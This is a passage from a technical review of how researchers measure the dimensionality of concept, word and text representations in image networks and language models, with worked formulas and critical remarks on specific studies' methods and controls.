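Whether the directions found in some animal words apply to others can be tested on held-out animal words. The embeddings of fifteen animal words span 14 dimensions around their mean. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a vector pointing in a random direction would have on average $14/4{,}096$, or 0.34%, of its squared length in that subspace. If five other animal words have 20% of theirs there, and non-animal words of similar frequency have 2%, the subspace has captured something general about how animals differ. The comparison with non-animal words is essential because real embeddings share strong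 directions unrelated to animals, so even unrelated words will exceed 0.34%.

Shuffling the labels is the right control for claims about how words are arranged within a category, for example that one direction orders animals by size. With 20 words in 19 dimensions, a linear fit can match any 20 numbers perfectly, so a perfect fit to the animals' weights is not evidence that the vectors encode weight. The fit stays perfect when the weights are shuffled among the animals. If the vectors do encode weight, predicting each animal's weight from a fit to the other 19 should work better with the true weights than with shuffled ones.

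## Dimension and learning a category from a few examples

The controls for word categories can show whether a low dimension is real, but not whether it is useful. One way to test its usefulness is to train a simple learner on a few vectors from a new concept and measure how the error depends on the shape of the concept's cloud of vectors. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of this kind of learning, originally to explain how people recognise an unfamiliar animal after seeing one or two pictures of it. Unlike a word category with one vector per member, each of their clouds contains vectors for many examples of a single concept, such as one for each of 500 photographs of coatis.

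### The error of a learner that averages

The learner receives $m$ examples of each of two concepts $a$ and $b$, say coatis and numbats, and averages each concept's vectors into a prototype. It then assigns any new vector to the nearer prototype. The network that produces the vectors does not change.

Let $x_a$ be the centre of cloud $a$ and $D_a$ its participation ratio. Let $R_a^2$ be the sum of its covariance eigenvalues, which is the mean squared distance of its points from the centre. The theory predicts that the learner misclassifies a new example of $a$ with probability $H(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $H(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

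$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\cdot\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD_a}+\dfrac{\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2}{m}+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}}.$$

The signal $\|\Delta x_0\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two centres divided by $R_a^2$. A bias also appears when the clouds differ in size. If $a$ is the larger cloud, the bias is negative and the learner mistakes more examples of $a$ for $b$ than examples of $b$ for $a$. In experiments by Sorscher and colleagues, a learner given one training image per flower recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos.

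The terms under the square root are noise. The overlap $\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2$ is the signal multiplied by the share of cloud $a$'s variance that lies along the line between the centres. Variation along that line moves some examples of $a$ towards $b$, so it causes errors however well the learner knows the centres. The overlap for cloud $b$ matters only because variation along the line shifts the prototype of $b$, and this effect shrinks as $m$ grows.

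The dimension term $1/(mD_a)$ comes from the same sort of shift. Write the new example as $x_a+\delta$, the two prototypes as $x_a+e_a$ and $x_b+e_b$, and the difference between the centres as $v=x_a-x_b$. Half the difference between the squared distances to the two prototypes is then

$$\tfrac12\|v\|^2+v\cdot(\delta-e_b)+\delta\cdot(e_a-e_b)+\tfrac12\left(\|e_b\|^2-\|e_a\|^2\right),$$

and the learner is right when this is positive. The product $\delta\cdot e_a$ measures how far the new example happens to share the peculiarities of the training examples. Its mean is zero and its variance is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2/m$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of cloud $a$. Dividing by $R_a^4$ gives $1/(mD_a)$. In a cloud with many directions of variation, two examples rarely deviate from the centre in the same way, so this product stays close to zero.

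The formula omits $\delta\cdot e_b$, which is small if the two clouds vary in different directions. If the clouds had the same covariance matrix, including this term would double the dimension term. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course paper that reviews the derivation, Kishida notes that Sorscher and colleagues found the omitted term to be small in real networks and in the brain.

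### From 10 dimensions to 40

Suppose the two clouds have equal radii and a signal of 0.3, and that neither varies along the line between the centres. The formula reduces to $\mathrm{SNR}=\tfrac12\|\Delta x_0\|^2\sqrt{mD}$. With five examples and ten dimensions it gives $0.15\sqrt{50}=1.06$, so the error is 14.4%. With 40 dimensions the ratio doubles to 2.12 and the error falls to 1.7%.

The radius is fixed in this comparison, so the 40-dimensional cloud has the same variance spread over more directions. Since only the product $mD$ matters here, quadrupling the dimension has the same effect as quadrupling the number of examples. Kishida writes that doubling the dimension is equivalent to halving the number of examples, but his own formula implies that it is equivalent to doubling it.

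The benefit is smaller if 5% of each cloud's variance lies along the line between the centres:

| Examples per concept | No overlap, $D=10$ | No overlap, $D=40$ | 5% overlap, $D=10$ | 5% overlap, $D=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| 50 | 0.04% | below 0.01% | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

With unlimited examples, the prototypes coincide with the centres and the dimension no longer affects the error. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in a related theory, in which the dimension term vanishes as the number of training samples grows, while the error from variation along the signal remains.

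### Evidence from image networks and the brain

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. They ran the learner on every pair of 1,000 concepts that the network had not been trained on. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example of each concept and 98.6% with five. With raw pixels or an untrained network, it was about 50–65%. The formula closely predicted the error for individual pairs, even though it approximates every cloud as an ellipsoid.

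The average participation ratio was about 35 in ResNet50's final hidden layer, which has 2,048 coordinates. It was about 12 in recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, though that figure is probably biased downward because there were only 50 images per object. The step from 10 to 40 dimensions is therefore realistic.

In practice, dimension rarely changes alone. In the early layers of the image networks, dimension rose steeply as accuracy improved. In the last few layers it fell, but accuracy kept improving because the centres moved apart relative to the radii. A layer with a lower dimension can therefore be better to learn from. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy across human visual cortex came from the distance between centres,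 whereas across most layers of image networks they came from dimension.

Sorscher and colleagues also obtained prototypes without any examples. They mapped GloVe word vectors for the names of concepts into the space of the images, using a rotation, a shift and a change of scale fitted on other concepts. These prototypes gave an accuracy of 93.4%, slightly better than prototypes made from one photograph. The error formula for this case has no dimension term, because a prototype made from a name is not affected by the peculiarities of a few sampled images.

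The benefit of a high dimension also depends on the learning rule. Instead of averaging each concept's examples, a learner could store them all and copy the label of the nearest one. According to a formula fitted to the ResNet50 results, this method outperforms averaging once there are about $e^{D/10}$ examples per concept, which is roughly three for $D=10$ and 55 for $D=40$.

### Tests on language models

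In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied the theory to few-shot classification of concept categories with embeddings from various layers of Llama-3-8B. They confirmed that it also applies to text-embedding-3-large, a dedicated embedding model from OpenAI. They report geometric properties, and changes in them across layers, that are unique to language models, so we can't infer how dimension changes in Llama from its rise and fall in image networks.

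Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested newer models with many examples per class. They used short children's stories and 320 common words, each occurring at least 1,000 times. For every occurrence, they took the hidden state of the preceding token, from which the model predicts the word. They assigned each hidden state to one of the 320 words by comparing it with each word's average vector. The assigned word was correct 54% of the time in Qwen3-8B, 55% in Llama-3.1-8B and 56% in OLMo2-13B, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

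Next, they rotated each cloud around its own centre by a random amount, and accuracy rose to 100% in all three models. Rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues of a cloud's covariance matrix, so the radius and participation ratio stay the same. The errors therefore came from the direction in which each cloud spread, not from its size or dimension. Before the rotation, a small part of the spread pointed towards the centres of a few rival words. For "forest" in Qwen3-32B, these were mainly "park", "garden" and "grass". In Qwen3-8B, about 3.5% of a cloud's variance lay along the direction of its strongest rival, compared with an average of 0.02% along a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space.

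This agrees with the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which only the overlap remains when the number of examples is unlimited. Avidan and colleagues derive a formula for accuracy that does not contain the participation ratio. After they fitted one scaling factor for the whole model, the formula's predictions for individual words in Qwen3-32B still correlated at 0.955 with the measured accuracies.

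Larger models were more accurate, but their clouds were not tighter. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, while the average cloud radius, divided by the distance from the cloud's centre to the origin, grew from 1.98 to 2.20. The share of a cloud's variance in the direction of its strongest rival fell from about 6% to 3%.

Each cloud, however, consists of contexts in which a certain word comes next, so it is not quite a concept. Many contexts allow several next words. For example, a child in a story may run into the forest or the garden, so a hidden state between the centres of the "forest" and "garden" clouds may reflect uncertainty about the next word rather than confusion between the two meanings.

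### Why capacity theory favours low dimensions

SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky published a theory in 2018 in which low-dimensional clouds are easier to separate than high-dimensional ones. They give each of $P$ clouds in a space of $N$ coordinates a random label, plus or minus. A flat boundary through the origin must then separate every point in the plus clouds from every point in the minus clouds. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which such a boundary usually exists.

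If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, a classical result. For very large clouds there is a short calculation. Suppose each cloud extends far in $D$ directions. The boundary must run parallel to all of them, since it would otherwise cut through the cloud. This uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions, and the $P$ centres have to be separated within the remaining $N-PD$. By the result for points, that is usually possible up to $P=2(N-PD)$, so

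$$\frac{P}{N}=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a boundary can separate about 390 large clouds if each has ten dimensions, but only 101 if each has 40. If the clouds are almost points, the limit is 8,192 regardless of their dimension.

Sompolinsky worked on both theories, and they are compatible because they address different problems. The averaging learner has to estimate the centres of the clouds from a few points, and a high dimension reduces the harm from errors in those estimates. Capacity theory concerns whether any suitable boundary exists given the complete clouds, so there is no sampling error for a high dimension to offset.

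They also count errors differently. If a cloud's points all lie at distance $R$ from its centre, spread evenly over $D$ directions, and are projected onto a random line in the $N$-dimensional space, their standard deviation along the line is $R/\sqrt N$, whatever $D$ is. The farthest that a projected point can lie from the projected centre is $R\sqrt{D/N}$, which doubles when $D$ goes from 10 to 40. An average error rate depends mostly on typical points, so the outermost ones hardly affect it. A boundary that has to classify every point correctly must also allow for the outermost points, which can lie farther along the line when $D$ is larger.

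If a model's clouds had 10 dimensions instead of 40 and kept the same radius, the learner in the example without overlap would make eight times as many errors after five examples, but nearly four times as many large clouds would fit. Whether a low dimension is good for a concept therefore depends on the task. Capacity also concerns separating clouds by arbitrary labels, which may group "dog" with "carburettor" and apart from "wolf", so a high capacity doesn't show that the clouds are arranged sensibly.

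### Prompts that lower the dimension

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used capacity to study how a prompt changes a language model's hidden states. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences that each carried a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. They then prompted the model under study to name a sentence's category, such as joy or fear. Some prompts contained an instruction with the list of categories, others contained solved examples, and a control prompt had neither.

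Kirsanov and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence and treated all sentences with the same label as one cloud. Solved examples lowered the participation ratio of these clouds in the early and middle layers and raised their capacity, but an instruction did not. At the last token, from which the model produces its answer, both kinds of prompt raised the capacity. For the instruction, they attribute the increase mostly to a lower dimension, together with changes in how the clouds lay relative to one another. Because both changed at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension.

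A few examples in a prompt lower the dimension, although in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues a high dimension helps with learning from a few examples. Both can be true because in the theory the vectors are fixed and the learner averages some of them, whereas examples in a prompt change the vectors themselves. Capacity then measures how well an ideal boundary could separate the resulting clouds.

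With up to five solved examples, the model was less accurate than with the instruction, although capacity at the last token was higher. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which five examples were used, while capacity barely changed. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the directions that separate the categories and those the output layer uses to choose a word. When they consistently swapped the labels in the examples, so that joyful sentences were labelled "Anger", capacity at the last token was about the same as with the correct labels, but the model failed to follow the new labelling.

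## Human rating scales and three dimensions of connotation

Long before language models existed, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as kind to cruel, then looked for a few underlying dimensions that could reproduce the ratings. Two recent papers apply the same procedure to a model's word vectors and find that three dimensions account for much of the variation there too.

### The semantic differential

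In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum called their technique the semantic differential. To avoid choosing the scales by hand, they read 40 nouns to about 200 students and asked for the first adjective that came to mind. They paired the most frequent answers with their opposites and added a few sensory scales such as bright–dark, for a total of 50. Then 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "lady", "sin", "tornado" and "sword", on every seven-point scale.

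Osgood and colleagues used factor analysis, which, like principal component analysis, describes many correlated variables in terms of a few. Evaluation (good–bad) accounted for 33.8% of the variance, potency (strong–weak) for 7.6% and activity (active–passive) for 6.2%. They could not interpret a fourth factor, which accounted for 1.5%.

The extracted factors left about half of the variance unexplained. Osgood and colleagues attributed this partly to unreliable answers and partly to an unknown number of further factors. The extracted factors explained 79% of the variance in good–bad and 73% in kind–cruel, but only 20% in near–far and 3% in wet–dry. The researchers described the poorly explained scales as largely denotative: they concern properties people perceive with the senses. Evaluation, potency and activity instead describe connotation, the attitude or feeling that a word carries.

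The participation ratio depends on all the variance, including the half that the three factors leave unexplained, so it need not be three. If that half is spread thinly over many directions, the ratio could be as high as about 8.

Evaluation was also much more stable than the other two factors. In a further study, 40 students matched adjectives with each other instead of rating concepts, choosing, for example, whether "relaxed" or "tense" goes better with "sharp". Across the 50 scales, the results correlated with those of the original study at 0.97 for evaluation, 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency, even though Osgood and colleagues had rotated the new factors to resemble the old ones as closely as possible.

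### Axes made from antonyms

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in embedding tables. Their human data came from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. The researchers kept the 301 words that are single tokens and 28 of the scales, dropping scales that were too similar to others, varied too much or had too few antonyms.

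For each scale they listed ten pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", and took the rows $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ for the two words of each pair. The average of the ten differences, each scaled to length 1, is the axis for that scale:

$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\|a_j^+-a_j^-\|}.$$

A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the axis. This gives a table of 301 words by 28 scores, in the same format as the averaged survey ratings.

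The scores from three sizes of Gemma-3 correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 gave similar but somewhat weaker results. The first three principal components explained 40–55% of the variance in the scores, compared with the 10.7% they would explain if all 28 axes were perpendicular and the scores uncorrelated. The first three components of the survey ratings explained an even larger share.

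The strongest component in Gemma was again evaluation. The second ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy rather than potency. The third was roughly activity.

They also compared the 28 scales pair by pair, which makes 378 pairs. For example, people who call something soft tend to call it kind, so those two scales correlate in the survey. In Gemma-3-12B, the correlations between scores matched the survey's correlations at 0.82 for the 301 words and at 0.73 for the whole vocabulary. The cosines between the axes matched the survey's correlations at 0.76. This match is better evidence about meaning than the 40–55% share because it depends on which axis belongs to which scale, and the share does not.

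Whitening, the rescaling that Park and colleagues use to separate concepts, lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 20% on average. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between axes is part of what the model has learned about the words, and that whitening removes it. However, whitening also magnifies the directions in which the vocabulary varies least. If those directions contain mostly noise, magnifying them would also lower the correlations.

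### Moving a word along one axis

If axes overlap, shifting a word toward "beautiful" should also shift it toward "kind". To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues scaled an axis to 35% of the length of a word's row in the embedding table, added it to the row, and then restored the row's original length. When the axis is perpendicular to the row, this turns the row by about 19 degrees. They asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel", and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

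Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across all pairs of scales, these off-target effects grew with the cosine between the two axes. For the most closely aligned pairs, they averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model and less in the larger ones.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Adding one axis to a word's vector changes the word's score on every overlapping axis in proportion to the cosine between the two axes, whatever the model does with the vector afterwards. The experiment also shows that the model's answers shift in the same way, which the geometry alone does not guarantee.

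### The same axes inside the model

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with hidden states. They put each of the 360 survey words into four short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states over the tokens and then over the prompts. They built 32 axes from antonyms in the same way, without scaling the individual differences to length 1. The main results come from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

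Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Three principal components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' scores. Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied principal component analysis to the 32 axis vectors themselves. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger. If the axes were perpendicular and equal in length, three components would account for 9.4%.

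The model's individual components did not line up well with those from the survey. Evaluation came first in both, but the second and third matched less closely. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which compares whole sets of components. Each of the 32 scales has three loadings from the survey and three from the model, which measure how strongly the scale contributes to each component. The method finds the weighted sums of the survey loadings and of the model loadings that correlate most strongly with each other, then finds two more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If all three correlations are high, the two sets of components span similar subspaces, even if the individual components point in different directions.

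The reported correlations are high for all three pairs. Because the method picks the best-matching sums, even unrelated loadings would give correlations above zero. For 32 scales and three components on each side, the squared correlations would average $3/31$ by chance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. The test also depends on the names of the axes, so it supports a real resemblance between the model and the survey. The resemblance applies to a three-dimensional subspace as a whole, and only evaluation can be identified as the same dimension in both.

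Steering a word's hidden state along one axis again changed the model's answers on other scales in proportion to the cosine between the axes. These changes were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the change on the scale Kozlowski and Boutyline were targeting.

### The ceiling set by the chosen axes

Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the axes, scaled to length 1, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The scores then have covariance

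$$A^{\top}\Sigma A,$$

which is a 28 by 28 matrix in the 2025 study and 32 by 32 in the 2026 study. The linear dimension of the scores therefore cannot exceed 28 or 32, even if the word vectors fill thousands of dimensions. Anything perpendicular to all the axes disappears before the analysis begins. Kozlowski and Boutyline acknowledge the limit of 32. Osgood and colleagues had already warned about factor analysis that "you only can get out what you put in".

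The dimension also falls below this ceiling whenever the axes overlap, regardless of how the words are distributed. Suppose the word vectors scatter evenly in every direction, so that $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$. The covariance of the scores is then $\sigma^2A^{\top}A$, and the entries of $A^{\top}A$ are the cosines between the axes. If every pair among 28 axes has a cosine of 0.2, one component accounts for $(1+27\times0.2)/28$, or 22.9%, of the variance, and the top three account for 28.6%. The overlap does reflect the model, since the axes come from its own vectors, but only its vectors for a few hundred antonyms that the researchers selected.

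A different selection of scales could give a different number of dimensions. Adding scales nearly synonymous with good–bad would increase the first component's share, although both papers limited this effect by removing scales that were too alike. Adding scales such as edible–inedible or indoor–outdoor would probably bring in new components. Most scales in the 2026 study come from a 1958 set meant to cover the semantic space thoroughly, and the rest mainly concern social attributes such as equal–unequal. Such ratings can show that "army" is more powerful than "lazy", but not that an army consists of soldiers or a city of streets and buildings.

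Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that much semantic information is surprisingly low-dimensional. Their results support this for connotation, but the information that distinguishes an army from a city may lie almost entirely outside the 28 axes.

### Random axes and the share of total variance

Both papers compare their results only with perpendicular axes, a baseline that is too easy to beat. A few dominant directions in the word vectors would make the scores look low-dimensional even if the axes meant nothing. Suppose three directions account for 60% of the variance in the word vectors and the rest is spread evenly over thousands of others. Each of 32 random axes would partly align with the three strong directions, and the top three components of the scores would account for about 64% of the variance in the scores.

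In the hidden-state results, much of the concentration of variance in the scores probably comes from the uneven spread of the word vectors. If the vectors were spread evenly and the axes were equally long, the scores would have the same variance shares as the axes. But three components account for more than 70% of the variance in the scores and only 33–45%, or slightly more, of the variance in the axes.

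Neither paper reports a suitable control, which would replace the antonyms for each axis with ten random pairs of words matched for frequency and part of speech. But random axes are unlikely to reproduce the match with the survey, so even without this control, there is evidence that the model arranges connotations much as people do.

The papers also do not report how much of the total variance in the word vectors the three dimensions explain. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose vectors have 3,072 coordinates, 32 axes span about 1% of the dimensions. If those axes captured 10% of the variance among the 360 words, three components with 70% of that would explain 7% of the total, and perhaps less, because overlapping axes count the direction they share several times. Kozlowski and Boutyline could have calculated the actual share from the word vectors and axes they already had. A share of 7% would mean that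 connotation is a small part of what the vectors contain, while a share of 50% would support a much broader claim about meaning.

### Six dimensions of answers about emotions

The number of dimensions also differs when researchers analyse a model's answers instead of its vectors. In *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) study appraisals. These are judgements about a situation that, according to a psychological theory, determine which emotion it produces. In a 2026 revision, they presented 270 everyday scenarios, each linked to one of 15 emotions, to 41 people and eight language models. Each scenario came with 17 questions, such as how pleasant or fair the situation was and how much effort it required. People and models answered on 11-point scales.

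The people's ratings had about six effective dimensions, and every model's had slightly fewer. The first principal component was pleasantness in both groups. The second depended most on effort for people, and on responsibility, one's own or someone else's, for the models. As with Osgood's scales, people and models most clearly share the evaluation dimension.

The small difference in dimension between people and models is weak evidence about how they differ. Each human profile averages the ratings of fewer than four people, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate the reliability of these averages at 0.44. Disagreement between raters adds variance that a model's single set of answers does not contain, which could explain the extra dimensions in people. The estimated dimension also changes considerably with the measure. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two emotions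 apart from the ratings, it relied on an effective 9.1 of the 17 questions for people and 2.8 to 4.0 for the models.

The 17 questions limit how many dimensions can be found, just as the 28 and 32 axes do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that these are dimensions of the answers. A model computes each answer from hidden states with thousands of coordinates, and six effective dimensions in the answers do not determine the dimension of those states. The states could vary in hundreds of directions that the questions don't measure. They could also lie along a single curve, because answers that depend on only one variable can still have a linear dimension of six.

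## Clouds of whole texts, by topic and by word order

Rating scales and questionnaires measure only the directions that researchers choose in advance. Clouds of whole texts avoid that restriction, but their dimension depends on what counts as a point. Some studies represent each text as one vector, so the cloud shows how texts differ. Others treat each token of a single text as a point, so the cloud shows how the tokens within that text differ. Scrambling the word order lowers the intrinsic dimension in the first design and raises it in the second.

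### Abstracts from six scientific fields

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, used one vector per text. They collected abstracts in computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics from a preprint server and dropped those filed under more than one field, which left 14,560 to 20,000 per field. They ran the abstracts through 11 models, from GPT-2 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. Within a field, fewer than 10% of the principal components often accounted for 90% of the variance.

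In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 10% is still about 410 directions. That is low compared with noise, since 20,000 random vectors with equal variance in every direction would need more than 3,000. A more useful comparison would be with the same number of abstracts drawn from all six fields, or with unrelated text. Without such a comparison, the result does not show that physics abstracts have a lower dimension than writing in general.

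The method may also have lowered the count. Saglam and colleagues describe a singular value decomposition of the data matrix but do not mention subtracting the mean. If they left the mean in and it made up 60% of the total squared length, the other components would need to cover only 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points to reach the 90% mark, or 75% of the variance around the mean.

Earlier studies had found that hidden states were most compressed in the middle layers, but Saglam and colleagues found this only in the Llama models. In the GPT and Gemma models, the early and final layers were the most compressed.

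### What a 90% threshold can leave out

Saglam and colleagues also looked at the abstracts that stood out along the weaker components, and found terms specific to subfields such as condensed matter and particle physics. They suggest that the strong components encode that a text is about physics, and the weak ones encode what kind of physics it is. The evidence comes from manual inspection, but if they are right, a variance threshold that drops the weak components could discard this distinction.

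Suppose that 410 directions share 90% of the variance of the physics abstracts equally, so that each has about 0.22%. The next direction has 0.1%, and it is the one that distinguishes the two subfields. Half of the abstracts scatter around $+a$ along this direction and half around $-a$, with a standard deviation of $s$ in each half. The variance along the direction is then

$$a^2+s^2.$$

If $a=5s$, a boundary at zero misclassifies an abstract only when it lies more than five standard deviations from its subfield's centre, towards the other centre, which happens about three times in ten million. The boundary would almost certainly separate 20,000 abstracts without error. Yet the 90% count stops at component 410, just before this one. If the subfields differ in no other direction, the 410 components kept can't distinguish them.

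The threshold also helps explain why two studies describe the hidden states of texts so differently. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) counted the components needed for 99% of the variance in the Pythia models. For 17-word passages of ordinary text, the count grew by 0.81 for every coordinate added to the model, so the components spanned most of the space. The study of abstracts used different texts and models, but much of the contrast with its 10% must come from the use of a 99% threshold instead of 90%.

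### Separable fields

The title of the paper by Saglam and colleagues referred to low-dimensional subspaces in the first version and refers to linear separability in the revised one. Neither property implies the other. Two clouds that each fill all 4,096 dimensions are linearly separable if they are far enough apart for a flat boundary to fit between them, while clouds that lie in the same plane can overlap completely, so that no flat boundary separates them.

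To test separability, Saglam and colleagues fitted a boundary to each of the 15 pairs of fields and checked whether it classified every abstract correctly. In the last layer of Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3, all 15 boundaries did. In most of the other large models, the only boundary that failed was the one between computer science and electrical engineering.

This separation could not happen by chance. With random labels, a flat boundary in 5,120 coordinates can usually separate at most about 10,000 points, and even the smallest pair of fields has more than 31,000. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, and a flat boundary can separate so few points whatever the abstracts are about.

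The increase with model size is harder to interpret. GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, separated none of the pairs perfectly; GPT-2 XL, with 1,600, separated eight; and every model with at least 3,072 separated 14 or 15. But average accuracy was already 96.7% in the smallest model. A boundary in a larger space has more weights that can be adjusted to fit the few abstracts still misclassified, and each boundary was tested on the same abstracts it was fitted to. Accuracy on held-out abstracts would show whether larger models organise the fields better.

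In another experiment, Saglam and colleagues masked the rarer words, which are more likely to be technical terms. Masking at the 10% level already made computer science and electrical engineering inseparable. The other pairs remained highly separable up to the 50–60% level, so a few keywords cannot explain the result, though each field's writing style still could.

Two sets of texts can also be separable when they differ little in meaning. Saglam and colleagues gave several models the same questions with and without one sentence telling them to reason step by step. The two sets of hidden states were separable even more often than those of the scientific fields. A small shift is enough for a boundary if it is consistent, as in the example of the two subfields.

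### Sentences with fewer independent choices

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues asked whether dimension reflects compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning comes from its parts and how they combine. They generated sentences from a fixed template, in which someone with a certain quality, nationality and job does something to an animal and then to another person. Each open slot had its own list of 50 words. They count 12 open slots, although the printed template has 13.

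They then tied neighbouring slots together in groups of $k$. With $k=3$, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, but "strong French doctor" cannot. By their count, a sentence has 12 independent choices when $k=1$, six when $k=2$, four when $k=3$ and three when $k=4$. Every word remains equally frequent as $k$ changes. For each setting they drew five samples of 10,000 sentences and measured the cloud of last-token hidden states in seven Pythia models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

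More independent choices gave a higher dimension at every layer, both by TwoNN and by the 99% count. But the TwoNN estimates did not match the number of choices. During training, the gap between $k=1$ and $k=4$ settled at around 25 dimensions, while the number of choices differs by only nine. There is no reason to expect a match, because a slot with 50 words is not one continuous variable, and its words could vary in up to 49 independent directions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences form a discrete set, so the idea of a manifold does not strictly apply.

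They then shuffled the words within each sentence. The TwoNN dimension dropped to a narrow, low range, and the 99% count rose. They also measured the surface complexity of each set of sentences by its size after compression with gzip, a common compression program. Over the eight sets (four values of $k$, ordered and shuffled), the 99% count had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with compressed size in seven of the nine models. For TwoNN, the correlation was between −0.36 and 0.05. They conclude that intrinsic dimension encodes meaning and linear dimension encodes surface form.

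This conclusion oversimplifies the data. Within both the ordered and the shuffled sentences, TwoNN and compressed size rise as $k$ falls. The overall correlation is near zero because shuffling makes sentences harder to compress but lowers TwoNN, which cancels the agreement within each group. When Lee and colleagues pooled sentences of several lengths in three Pythia models, TwoNN correlated with compressed size at 0.5 to 0.6. The claim that TwoNN reflects meaning therefore depends on the comparison with shuffled sentences.

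In this design, shuffling changes the distribution of last words as well as the meaning. An ordered sentence always ends in one of 50 jobs, so each job ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any word can come last, and each job ends only about 12 sentences. The cloud contains only the last token's state from each sentence, which presumably depends heavily on the last word. Part of the drop in TwoNN could therefore come from breaking the cloud into many small groups. Shuffling every word except the last would separate this effect from the loss of meaning.

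The training records are better evidence that meaning plays a role. Early in training, the number of independent choices affected TwoNN for both shuffled and ordered sentences. After about 1,000 training steps, the effect nearly disappeared for shuffled sentences but remained for ordered ones. The models' scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same point. The link between the 99% count and compressed size was already present before training. So TwoNN depends on something the model learns about word order, even if the last word accounts for some of the difference.

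Pythia-160M was an exception, with a negative correlation between the 99% count and compressed size. In its middle layers, a few coordinates had such large values that fewer than 50 components held 99% of the variance of the shuffled sentences. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio but set it aside because it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, which they thought was impossible for a linear dimension. That limit applies to the number of directions needed to contain a cloud, but the participation ratio weights directions by their variance and can be lower.

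### The tokens of a single text

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treated each text as a separate cloud of points. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large collection drawn from 22 kinds of source, cut each text to 1,024 tokens and used its tokens' hidden states as the points. For most results they estimated the dimension with the generalised ratio method of Denti and colleagues, comparing the distances from each token to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B.

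The dimension typically peaked at around ten, in the early to middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues cut a text into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and shuffled them. The peak was higher when the blocks were smaller. In a second test, they replaced between 10% and 100% of the words with random ones. The dimension was already higher at 10% and stopped rising at around 40–60%.

Shuffling therefore has the opposite effect on intrinsic dimension here. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both effects with Llama and the same 2,244 texts, so the choice of model or corpus does not explain the reversal. Shuffling lowered the dimension when they used only the last token of one 20-token passage from each text, and raised it when they used all the tokens of one text.

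Their explanation is not fully consistent. They write that points with shared meaning have a lower dimension, which fits the tokens of one text. But they also write that shuffled passages have a lower dimension because their last tokens share less meaning.

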